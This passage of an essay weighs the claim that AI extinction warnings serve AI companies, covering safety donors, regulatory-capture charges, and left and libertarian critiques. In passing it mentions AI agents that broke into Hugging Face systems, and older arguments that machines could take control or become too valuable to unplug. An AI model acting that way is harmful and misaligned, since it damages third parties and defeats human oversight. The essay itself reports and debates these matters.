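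The objection also comes from the left. James Hughes, who runs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and the neuroscience researcher Eli Sennesh make it in *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*, an essay they discussed in Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times* (2025). They don't think the left should abandon futurism to billionaires. The charge of conspiracy theory seems too harsh for Gebru and Torres, who mostly describe open friendships, published books and public grants, but it is fairer when applied to some of the acronym's later users. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, writes of a "cult of AI" that ultimately aims to replace democracy with rule by oligarchs. That may describe some billionaires, but it is a strange description of people who spend their careers asking governments to restrain the companies.

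A more modest version of the claim is easier to defend. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) describes TESCREAL as a set of "distinct but overlapping communities" and says that much of AI safety emerged from their ideas. This is true, and it is enough to support the claim about funding, which requires only that donors and recipients know and trust one another.

### What the safety donors paid for

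The main donor has been Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It gives away most of the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In March 2017 it granted OpenAI, then purely a nonprofit, $30 million over three years. OpenAI has since put its early donations at roughly $135 million, so the grant was more than a fifth of them. Open Philanthropy's director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. The published grant notice disclosed that he was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario, who was then at OpenAI. Both Amodeis later helped found Anthropic.

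Anthropic's first large investors came from the same circle. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of the Future of Life Institute, led a round of $124 million in May 2021, and Moskovitz took part. In April 2022 Anthropic raised another $580 million. About $500 million of that, or roughly 70 percent of the two rounds combined, came from the cryptocurrency businessman Sam Bankman-Fried, who was then effective altruism's most celebrated donor and is now serving 25 years in prison for fraud. Gebru was right about the amount when she said that Anthropic "got hundreds of millions of dollars from Effective Altruism", but the money came from individuals who expected a share of the company in return, not from a movement making gifts.

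This is good evidence for the effect reading, because people who feared a race to build AGI helped pay for two of the companies now racing. Moskovitz more or less concedes the outcome. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Matrice Jacobine, 2026) reproduces his statement to the *New York Times* that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing" and that every company at the frontier should slow down. In early 2025 they moved their Anthropic stake, now worth billions, to a nonprofit so that they wouldn't profit personally. Their spokesman would not name the nonprofit. The transfer removes a personal financial motive, but the nonprofit will still have more to give away if Anthropic's shares rise.

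People in the same network have also acted against a company's commercial interests. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Two of the four directors who voted him out had links to effective altruism: Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, and Tasha McCauley had been on the board of a charity that housed several of the movement's organisations. Investors were furious, nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman returned within five days. The dismissal seems unlikely to have served OpenAI, though Altman's quick return suggests that safety donors had bought less control than they thought.

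### The money after Anthropic's share sale

Until recently, money flowed mostly from safety donors to AI companies. After Anthropic's share sale in November 2026, far larger sums may flow the other way. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their equity, about $112 billion at the offer price. The company also plans to put 5 percent of its shares, worth around $75 billion at that price, into a public benefit fund. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organisations.

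Torres calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (2026) and expects billions of dollars to reach the effective altruism movement. Anthropic's leaders have kept their distance from the label, and Daniela Amodei told *WIRED* in 2025 that she didn't identify with it. But Jared Kaplan, another founder, remembers once discussing with Dario Amodei which charitable causes could do the most good, the question effective altruists ask.

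The most likely problem for people who rely on outside checks of AI companies is that the checkers have a conflict of interest. Redwood Research, one of the two outside groups that OpenAI brought in after its agents attacked Hugging Face, is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to Stan (2026) in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if the listings go ahead. Stan concludes that independent scrutiny of AI is becoming dependent on what investors think AI companies are worth. An evaluator funded this way might hesitate to publish something that would halve Anthropic's share price. The Hugging Face report is weak evidence on this point, and a harsh report on Anthropic would be a better test, because the Hugging Face report embarrassed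 OpenAI, which a donor with Anthropic shares might not mind.

Some of the money will go to causes outside AI. The Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) announces that Coefficient has promised the foundation part of that equity. Coefficient also made its largest-ever grant in August 2026, for mosquito nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. These commitments count against the idea that effective altruists devote all their resources to preventing extinction. However, they don't help with discrimination or surveillance, and the promised equity gives a malaria charity a financial interest in the success of AI companies.

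### Policy fellows in Washington

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of AI advisers in Washington. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, had placed the advisers as fellows at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and with the House and Senate committees most involved in AI legislation. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows. Critics told Politico that the fellows were steering lawmakers towards a focus on extinction risk and towards licensing, which would suit OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which have ties to the same donors. Horizon denied that its programme promoted any particular policy.

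Outside organisations have paid for congressional fellows for decades, because Congress has few experts of its own. Any funder could abuse the practice. That December, Politico reported that companies including Google and Microsoft were helping to fund another set of AI fellows in Congress, through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. A company that wanted a friendly adviser in a senator's office could therefore get one without help from people worried about extinction.

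The reporting showed that the fellows had access, but not that they had influence. To show influence, someone would have to find a bill that changed because a fellow worked on it, or compare committees that had such fellows with similar committees that didn't. The broad outcome doesn't suggest a takeover, since three years later Congress still hasn't passed a licensing law for advanced AI.

### Who funds the critics

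AI ethics also has wealthy backers. DAIR began in 2021 with $3.7 million from the Ford, MacArthur and Rockefeller foundations, the Kapor Center and George Soros's Open Society Foundations. The AI Now Institute had early ties to the industry it studies. When Meredith Whittaker and Kate Crawford founded it in 2017, Whittaker worked at Google and Crawford at Microsoft Research. Torres is setting up an "anti-TESCREAL institute" and, in *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL* (2026), has invited potential funders to get in touch.

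The two sets of donors also overlap as investors. When the administrators of Bankman-Fried's bankrupt exchange sold its Anthropic shares in 2024, the Ford Foundation was among the buyers. Ford also funds DAIR's research, but its investment in Anthropic has evidently not softened Gebru, who regularly attacks the company. Her case is a reason to be careful about inferring people's opinions from their funding, including those of safety researchers on Coefficient grants.

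Redwood's one grant, though, is almost ten times what DAIR had at its start. Donors may not change anyone's mind, but they decide who among those already holding a view can afford to work on it full time. If work on extinction risk had attracted $3.7 million and work on algorithmic discrimination $36 million, legislators would probably have heard from different experts.

### What the origin of a belief can tell

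A belief's origins don't show that it is false. Galton, who founded eugenics, also developed the statistical methods of correlation and regression, and AI ethics researchers use both to measure discrimination. Few people would say this discredits their results. Similarly, transhumanism's descent from eugenics doesn't settle whether a superintelligent machine would be dangerous.

*Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the same method to the critics, tracing their talk of utopia and apocalypse to theological disputes of the early and middle twentieth century. Even if the essay has the history right, Gebru and Torres could still be right about Silicon Valley.

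The origin of a belief does matter when the only evidence for it is someone's word. Most outsiders can't judge the case for extinction risk themselves, so they rely partly on what insiders think. It then helps to know whether insiders formed their views by looking at AI systems or already held them before joining the industry, and whether they would believe the same thing if it were false. Coxon had probably absorbed the idea of dangerous superintelligence before he worked at a laboratory, so his belief in it adds little evidence. His reports about his colleagues and the summer's security incidents add more, because he couldn't have learned about those from his friends in London. Hinton's change of mind is better evidence than a lifelong believer's warning or a lifelong sceptic's dismissal, because something he saw must have caused it.

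Talking Points Memo gets the balance about right. It finds the popular versions of effective altruism, rationalism and longtermism absurd and says their prominence among doomers gives it "a lot of pause", but it refuses to conclude from this that AI is safe.

The eugenics history is more relevant to the question of whom AI companies would serve if they succeeded. Someone who thinks intelligence is what makes a life valuable may build a future with little room for disabled people. That would be a reason not to let a few founders decide what future to build, even if their machines were perfectly safe.

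### Warnings older than the industry

Philip Ball's article in *Prospect* carries the line that AI's power to destroy humanity is a story "imposed by the AI industry itself". His text is more careful. He says the industry exploited a long history of tales about intelligent machines, cultivated a myth of its own genius, and has been so successful that its leaders now seem to believe the myth. He also points out that Coxon and Hubinger said nothing new, citing Bostrom's *Superintelligence* from 2014, though the idea is much older than that.

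In a talk in Manchester in about 1951, "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory", Alan Turing argued that once machines could think, they would soon overtake people, since they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control," he said, referring his audience to Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*. In a BBC broadcast the same year, he wondered whether people might keep such machines under control by turning off the power at strategic moments.

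Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, came closer to the modern argument in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* in 1960. He warned that a machine may act too fast for anyone to intervene, so people had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". His example was a machine that learns to fight wars by playing war games. If the games reward the wrong thing, it could win on points at the cost of the nation's survival. Wiener was unsympathetic to large companies. In 1949 he wrote to Walter Reuther, the head of the car workers' union, to warn that automatic factories would put people out of work. He evidently saw no conflict between worrying about unemployment and worrying about machines that nobody could stop.

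The computer industry of the time didn't welcome Wiener's warning. A few months later, in 1960, Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer whose draughts-playing program Wiener had discussed, published a refutation in *Science*. Samuel argued that a machine has no will of its own and that any intentions it seems to have come from its programmers. Richard Seymour and Gebru now make a similar argument to criticize the industry, whereas Samuel was defending it against a critic.

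I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing to break German codes, published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* in 1965. He reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine better than people at all intellectual activities could design an even better machine, leading to an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

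These texts show that today's companies didn't invent the story, but the companies' money and prestige may still have made an old speculation into front-page news, which is Ball's better point. Good's paper also gives some support to Gebru and Torres, because he both wanted and feared the machine. He opened the paper by claiming that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". In a 1998 autobiographical note, he wrote that he now suspected "survival" should be "extinction", because international competition would keep people from stopping the machines.

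## How the libertarian version of the charge differs

Marc Andreessen also accuses AI companies of using extinction warnings to protect themselves. His version of the charge starts from libertarianism, a general distrust of state interference in business and private life. He and Gebru are suspicious of many of the same executives, but he wants fewer rules for AI and she wants more. Torres traces Andreessen's expectations for AI to the same movements as the doomers' expectations.

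### Bootleggers and Baptists

Andreessen co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, or a16z. On 6 June 2023, a week after the extinction statement, he published an essay that borrows a model from the economist Bruce Yandle.

Yandle set out the model in 1983, when he was executive director of the Federal Trade Commission. In the 1970s he had reviewed proposed regulations for a government council, expecting to teach the regulators some economics. He recalls in *Bootleggers and Baptists* that many of them already knew it, and that some companies feared he would succeed in getting rid of costly rules. His example of the model was the laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for these laws because they object to alcohol. Bootleggers, who sell it illegally, gain a day each week without legal competition. The two groups never have to meet. The Baptists give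 politicians a respectable reason for the law, so the bootleggers don't have to explain why they want it, and regulators are content because the law is easy to administer.

The model explains who supports a law, but it leaves open whether the Baptists are right about drink. It also doesn't fit AI companies perfectly. A bootlegger profits from the Sunday law by ignoring it, whereas OpenAI would have to obey any licensing law it asked for. Yandle's example of London's weavers is closer. In the thirteenth century, they obtained a provision in Magna Carta requiring all cloth in the realm to match the London dimensions. They had to obey the rule too, but they already made cloth that way. Similarly, a law requiring published safety plans adds little expense for a company that already publishes one.

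Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*, moves the example to Prohibition, the American alcohol ban of the 1920s. His Baptists sincerely believe that AI may kill everyone. His Bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation created a "cartel of government-blessed AI vendors", safe from startups and open-source competitors. He thinks the Bootleggers usually win, and cites the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed after the financial crisis to deal with banks that were too big to fail. Those banks are now much larger. This is weak evidence, because JPMorgan Chase, for example, took over Bear Stearns and Washington Mutual in 2008, before the law existed, and the big banks fought many of its provisions.

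Much of Andreessen's essay would be familiar to readers of Bender or Gebru. He repeats John von Neumann's jibe about Robert Oppenheimer, that some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin, which is more or less the hype claim. He says that AI is code that people own and control, and that it will no more come alive than a toaster will. He calls the AI risk movement an apocalypse cult with wealthy donors. He also says that Bootleggers profit even when the Baptists are sincere, and even when the Baptists are right, which is the effect reading of the gatekeeper claim.

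Andreessen's accusation would also cover Gebru, because he includes the "AI ethicist" among the professions "paid to be doomers". He treats complaints about biased algorithms, hate speech and misinformation as a new form of social media censorship, and he denies that AI will cause mass unemployment or crippling inequality. The only danger he accepts is that AI will help bad people do bad things, and he says he knows of no proposed bad use that isn't already illegal. That answer assumes a human culprit, but in the Hugging Face break-in, hundreds of AI agents did something that would be a crime for a person, and nobody seems to have intended it.

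### Ng and LeCun on open models

In October 2023 two prominent AI researchers made a narrower accusation about open models. An open model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download, run and alter it.

Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain laboratory and taught Sam Altman at Stanford, told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies "would rather not have to try to compete with open source" and were therefore creating fear of human extinction, according to LinuxInsider's *AI Expert Claims Big Tech Using Fear of AI*. He called that fear "a weapon for lobbyists". His version of the charge alleges intent, but he named no document or meeting to support it. SiliconANGLE (2023) quotes him calling licensing a "massively, colossally dumb idea", though he favoured "thoughtful regulation". In *Keep Open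 Source Free!* (2023), a letter to his readers, he urged governments not to outlaw open-source software or stifle its development.

In a post of 29 October that DailyAI reproduces, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei of "massive corporate lobbying" and of attempting regulatory capture. He did not accuse Hinton and Bengio of lobbying, but said they were giving the lobbyists ammunition. The roles match those in Yandle's account, in which sincere campaigners help businesses that profit from regulation. LeCun feared that a few companies on the American west coast and in China would control "people's entire digital diet". The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown* reports that he found it "incredibly arrogant" of leading companies to claim that only they could develop AI safely. Tech Newsday's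 *Meta’s chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023) also attributes to him the claim that the warnings distract from neglected harms, including worker exploitation.

I think open models are where the libertarian case is hardest to answer.

A company can't take back a model's weights once it has published them, so any rule that requires developers to be able to withdraw a dangerous model would in effect forbid open release, whether or not its drafters intended that.

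In March 2023, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had been wrong to share its work openly, because such models would one day make it easy to cause great harm. But he admitted that "the safety side is not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side" (Fortune, 2023). This shows a commercial motive for keeping OpenAI's own models closed, but not that OpenAI wanted a law to close anyone else's. Altman told senators that May that he didn't want to slow down open-source projects.

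By 2026 the suspicion centered on Anthropic. Twenty-five companies published the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* on 24 July, and Anthropic did not sign it. According to State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic*, Amodei answered that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". A company could say this truthfully and still support rules that open models would struggle to meet.

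### Sacks against Anthropic

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, turned the charge into something close to government policy. On 13 October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, shared an essay called "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear", in which he described AI as a "real and mysterious creature" (quoted in Nextgov, *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies*, 2025). Sacks replied the next day that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also held the company "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was hurting startups (Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, 2025).

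The quarrel was partly about who should make the rules. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) reports that the White House had backed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Anthropic called the moratorium "too blunt" and endorsed California's SB 53 after it failed.

Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Amodei (2025) replied more fully a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He wrote that SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He also said that damaging startups would make no sense for Anthropic because they are among its most important customers. Anthropic would prefer a single federal standard, he wrote, but thought AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress.

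The exemption is the strongest of these points, because a law can hardly drive companies out of business if it doesn't cover them. Amodei overstates it slightly, since smaller developers that train a model above the law's computing threshold still have a few duties, such as reporting serious incidents. The point about customers is weaker, because Anthropic has a commercial reason to help a startup that buys Claude to build an accounting program, but not one that wants to replace Claude.

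Sacks's charge was about intent, but he published no evidence of what Anthropic's leaders had planned. Albergotti (2025) judged from long experience of corporate spin that Clark and Amodei weren't faking their fears (*White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*). That is one journalist's impression, but it fits the fact that they held these fears before they founded Anthropic.

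The argument resumed in August 2026 on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. The investor Gavin Baker said he had heard that Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic's spokeswoman called this "complete and utter nonsense". Amodei replied that whether regulation leads to capture "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of" (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). He said Anthropic tried to propose rules that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Sacks answered that any AI agency would be a "DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue driving licences, and that models would queue for approval while China carried on. He summed up the disagreement by saying that Amodei thinks frontier AI is "too powerful to distribute", while his own side thinks it is "too powerful to centralize".

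### The charge after Coxon's resignation

On 10 September 2026, two days after Jacob Coxon's thread, the conservative blog Legal Insurrection published Stauffer's *Real Threat or PR Stunt?* (2026), which linked the warnings to a push for new regulation. Five days later, the same site published LaChance's *Mollie Hemingway* (2026), which reported that Hemingway, a conservative editor, thought the people behind the "hysteria" wanted control in a "post-Trump environment" so that they could go on censoring. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) extended this charge to METR, the evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face attack, and compared AI safety experts with the people who had policed disinformation on social media. Andreessen had made much the same comparison in 2023. The comparison fits METR badly, because its Hugging Face report was about a computer break-in,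 not anyone's opinions.

Sacks, who had left his White House post in March but still chaired the president's council of science advisers, made a more careful argument. In his essay on pacing the frontier, Amodei had proposed that the main companies slow down together, with outside evaluators working inside their offices. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports Sacks's reply that Anthropic and OpenAI should go ahead and slow down if they were worried, because the easiest way to avoid superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". Sacks said they should stop asking the government to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" and to create an approval process that would override product liability. He also disputed METR's independence, as Gebru did a few weeks later.

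This tests sincerity well for one company acting alone, but poorly for two or more. If Anthropic slows down by itself, OpenAI overtakes it and the world is no safer. If the two agree to slow down together, as Sacks was telling them to, the competition law he wanted to keep may treat their agreement as a cartel.

The columnist Erick Erickson assembled the longest list of suspicious connections in The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026). He wrote that the first three accounts to spread Coxon's thread belonged to people whose groups receive money through a fund that directs the giving of Jaan Tallinn, an Anthropic investor. He added that Coxon had taken a scholarship from Dustin Moskovitz's foundation in 2022, and that 76 percent of a sample of 3,500 reposting accounts were foreign. At the end he disclosed that Claude, Anthropic's model, had written nearly all of the column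 after he asked it to put the connections together.

Some of these connections are real, and they overlap with what Gebru and Torres say about funding. They are also to be expected if Coxon came from a small community whose members know each other. The foreign accounts mean very little, because Coxon grew up partly in London and most X users live outside the United States. The column also says that Moskovitz led Anthropic's first large funding round, but Tallinn did.

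Donald Trump went further than Sacks and then partly reversed his position. On 14 September he called fears that AI will destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). On 4 October he set up a task force on AI under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the country far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

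Trump therefore kept opposing strict rules even as he changed what he said about the danger. Between his comments about a "hoax" and those about guardrails, he signed the voluntary accord with the heads of the leading companies, including Amodei. Libertarians who fear a licensing agency could accept the accord because it creates no agency and keeps no startup out of the market, but Gebru considered it self-policing.

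### Who makes the charge, and what they stand to gain

Some people hold this view on principle. Yandle applied his theory to railways, oil, cars and telephones decades before AI companies existed. The Federalist Society, a network of conservative and libertarian lawyers, published a blog post in 2023 warning that President Biden's executive order on AI could create monopolists, as its members might warn about rules for any industry. A consistent libertarian should also object when the state helps AI companies. Andreessen objects only in part. He says that startups should get no government assistance, but he also supports industrial policy, since he wants government, industry and science to act "in concert" to make American AI dominant.

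Investors have more at stake. Analytics India Magazine reported in mid-2023 that the investment firm a16z had raised $32.4 billion across 27 funds and made 1,416 investments. In an essay on policymakers, a16z repeats the Baptists and bootleggers argument and gives it as its reason for building a political programme. In August 2025 the firm helped launch Leading the Future, a campaign fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI.

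The same examples show that a16z isn't simply defending small companies against large ones. TechCrunch reported that it had bought shares in OpenAI in April 2023, two months before Andreessen's essay. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was another of Leading the Future's founding donors. It would be strange for him to support this cause if OpenAI were relying on heavy regulation to keep competitors out.

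Sacks made policy while he was still an investor. In November 2025, the *New York Times* counted 449 of his holdings in companies with ties to AI. He had ethics waivers from the White House and denied having a conflict of interest. LeCun worked for Meta, which was then giving away its Llama models and would have lost a good deal from limits on open release. Ng runs a fund that starts AI companies, and in 2024 he joined the board of Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, so he now has interests on both sides of the dispute.

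Andreessen's financial interest in AI doesn't make the charge false, just as Anthropic's doesn't make its warnings false. But someone who discounts Amodei's warnings because he profits from AI should discount Andreessen's reassurance too.

### Where the two versions agree and disagree

| Question | AI ethics version | Libertarian version |
|---|---|---|
| Who benefits? | Incumbent firms and their investors | Incumbent firms with closed models, and the safety groups their investors fund |
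| Who is harmed? | People whom AI already hurts, such as data labellers and wrongly arrested suspects | Startups, developers of open models, and customers with fewer products to choose from |
| How does the extinction narrative work? | It diverts attention, inflates products, moves blame to machines and makes firms look indispensable | It creates a panic, and lawmakers respond with costly rules that only rich firms can meet |
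| Are present harms real? | Yes, and they matter most | Disputed: Andreessen treats many as a pretext for censorship, while LeCun accepts some |
| What should the state do? | Enforce existing law and add strict rules on present conduct | Enforce existing law, with no licences or approvals and no barriers to open models |
| Which firms stand accused? | All the large ones, including Meta | Mainly Anthropic and OpenAI, and in 2023 Google DeepMind |

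Both versions assume that frightened lawmakers turn to the companies that seem to understand the danger, and that those companies can use this trust to get rules that suit them. Andreessen argues that the companies are escaping competition, whereas Gebru argues that they are escaping accountability.

The replies to Amodei's essay show this because people on both sides responded to the same proposal within a few days. Sacks objected that Amodei wanted the state to get involved, while Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, objected that Amodei wanted to be in charge. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares. He saw this as a reason for regulation that the industry doesn't write. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way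 to Regulate AI*, argued similarly, calling Trump a fool for saying that no regulation was needed and warning readers not to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

The two sides agree most on liability. Sacks wants product liability to discipline AI companies, and Gebru wants existing law to hold them responsible for what they build. They would probably disagree about how easy it should be to win a liability case, and Gebru also wants permits.

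### A licence to train very large models

Suppose Congress required a licence to train a model using more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's two bills. An applicant would have to submit a safety plan, pay outside auditors to check it and wait for a new agency to approve it. Altman proposed a similar scheme in 2023.

A libertarian would first object to the cost of applying for approval. If each application costs $10 million, a company that spends $2 billion on training a model pays an extra 0.5 percent, while a challenger that spends $100 million pays an extra 10 percent. Waiting for a decision also hurts the challenger more, because it has no older models to sell in the meantime. And the agency would probably ask how the developer could withdraw the model if it proved dangerous, but nobody can withdraw a model after publishing its weights.

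Amodei answers that a high threshold spares small companies. A startup that builds a product on someone else's model would never need the licence. The Patriot Post column seems to overlook that a model below the threshold needs no approval when it predicts that under a rule based on model size "Anthropic clears the threshold and startups do not". The challenger with $100 million isn't spared, though. Neither man mentions that the threshold could also penalise less skilled companies. By Jared Kaplan's account, Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, so it might need no licence for them. A competitor that needed more computing power to reach the same ability would have to apply, which would create the barrier libertarians fear even if nobody intended it.

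A critic from AI ethics would first object that a licensed model could still help a landlord reject tenants unfairly, and that its maker could still have used writers' books without paying for them. The company might even cite the licence in court as proof that it had been careful. The agency would need people who understand large models, and most of them work for the companies it would license.

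Up to this point the two objections are compatible, and both critics might vote against the bill, but they would disagree about how to amend it. If Congress made applicants test for discrimination, disclose their training data and pay data labellers properly, the AI ethics critic would like the bill better. The libertarian would object that these requirements raise the challenger's costs and let a political agency decide what a model may say. If Congress dropped the licence altogether, the libertarian would be satisfied, but the AI ethics critic would object that the same companies remained, with no new rules.

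Erickson's column cites the Civil Aeronautics Board as a warning, but the Board controlled routes and fares. A separate agency, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), certifies that aircraft and airlines are safe. After Congress deregulated routes and fares in 1978, new airlines entered the market even though they still needed safety certificates. So a safety licence need not protect incumbents as a licence to compete does. But the FAA also let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. AI ethics critics expect this kind of failure, in which an agency defers to a company because the company has the engineers.

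Neither objection shows whether the licence would be worth having. If a model above the threshold had even a small chance of killing millions of people, a 10 percent surcharge on a challenger would be a cheap precaution. Andreessen concedes this when he remarks that Bootleggers profit even when the Baptists are right, so his case also needs his separate argument that AI won't kill anyone.

### Whether each version meets its own standard

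Andreessen writes that anyone who takes a salary or grants "to foster AI panic" is probably a Bootlegger. By that standard, people who earn money from AI and call for fewer rules are suspect too. Alan Jacobs, a literary scholar who annotated the essay, objected that Andreessen never asks about his own motives, although he will be much richer if AI succeeds. Yandle's theory can also apply to people who want fewer rules. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a paper by another economist with government experience, applies it to a deregulating administration and finds that the pattern is universal, though different moral arguments win under different presidents. In a campaign to deregulate AI, the Baptists would be people who sincerely care about free speech or staying ahead of China, and the Bootleggers would be investors.

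Opposing all AI rules does serve large firms. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, and they save more money than any startup when such a bill fails. Libertarians can reasonably answer that they object to privilege, not profit, and that a company gains no advantage over its rivals when they all escape a rule. Andreessen adds that sellers get rich by reaching the largest possible market, so competition will push prices down and spread the benefits. Amodei replies that AI concentrates economic power even without regulation, because training and running powerful models takes so much computing power. He says open models only partly help, since they need that computing power too. If he is right, keeping the state out won't produce the open competition Andreessen describes. Keeping the state out also does nothing for someone harmed by a faulty system, who has no reason to care whether the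 company responsible was large or small.

The AI ethics version has a similar problem, because strict rules on present harms can favour firms with large legal departments. The best evidence comes from privacy law, which is Meredith Whittaker's preferred remedy. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied more than 27,000 websites around the time the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in May 2018. They found that sites cut their use of outside technology vendors by 15 percent for European visitors, and that concentration among vendors rose by 17 percent, mainly because sites were more likely to keep those owned by Google and Facebook. Most of the change had faded by the end of the year, but it lasted among advertising vendors, which regulators watched most closely.

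Defenders of such rules can accept that they are harder on small companies. Kahn gives the example of food-safety rules, which big restaurant chains probably find easier to follow than a family business does. San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, and the public is better off with the rules. Critics in AI ethics can also choose remedies that don't favor companies able to handle more paperwork. A ban on police use of facial recognition is no harder for a small company to obey than for a large one, and competition law is aimed at dominant firms.

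Liability looks like the fairest remedy for large and small companies alike, as The Patriot Post column argues, because an audit costs roughly the same for everyone while damages grow with the harm a product does. In practice, it can favour either group. One large judgment could ruin a startup, while OpenAI's lawyers would fight the same judgment for years. But a startup with no assets may also take risks that a rich company wouldn't, knowing that nobody could collect damages from it. Europe will soon provide some evidence, because its strict product liability rules will cover standalone software from 9 December 2026, whatever the size of the company that made it.

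## Critics of Big Tech who accept the extinction warning

Some writers and politicians distrust AI companies as much as Timnit Gebru does, but think the extinction warnings may well be true. Many of them want the law to stop companies from building AI systems much more powerful than today's. If extinction warnings mainly serve large technology companies, these critics are unknowingly helping the companies they distrust.

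### The left-wing case for alarm

In *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, a cover story for the socialist magazine Jacobin, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2024) complained that the left wrote about biased algorithms and lost jobs but had little to say about whether AI could kill everyone. He thought that if "certain techies" were the only people willing to discuss how fast AI was improving, lawmakers would listen mostly to them. This reverses the gatekeeper claim, because critics who dismiss the danger may themselves be leaving the companies as the only experts lawmakers hear from. Kristian Lum, an AI ethics researcher, expressed a similar worry in May 2023, tweeting that language models certainly threatened the credibility of her own field if its members kept calling them snake oil.

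Lovely argues that companies competing for market share cut corners on safety, and that they give their systems more autonomy because autonomous systems make more money. He doubts the common suggestion that someone could just unplug a dangerous machine, because by then it might be the most valuable thing in existence, and unplugging the New York Stock Exchange might be easier. On this view, extinction risk is a consequence of the corporate power that Meredith Whittaker criticises, so people who worry about either have reason to worry about both.

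Lovely concludes that the conflict is "capitalism versus humanity". In *My Cover Story in Jacobin*, a post in his newsletter Obsolete, he describes it as a divide between people trying to make AI more profitable and people trying to make it more human. This is a bit too neat, since people who feared AI helped to found OpenAI and Anthropic, and technology fortunes pay for much of AI safety. Lovely himself writes that the most ambitious and risk-tolerant believers started the companies, and he discloses that he once received a grant from a fund that Open Philanthropy supports.

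To test the idea that Big Tech promotes the extinction narrative, Lovely also looked at who had signed the 2023 extinction statement. By then it had nearly 700 signatories, most of them academics. The only one who ran a publicly traded company was Dustin Moskovitz, the main safety donor. Nobody from Amazon, Apple, IBM or the leading makers of AI hardware had signed, nor had any Meta executive. This is decent evidence against an industry-wide campaign, though it slightly overstates the industry's restraint, because senior executives at Microsoft and Google did sign.

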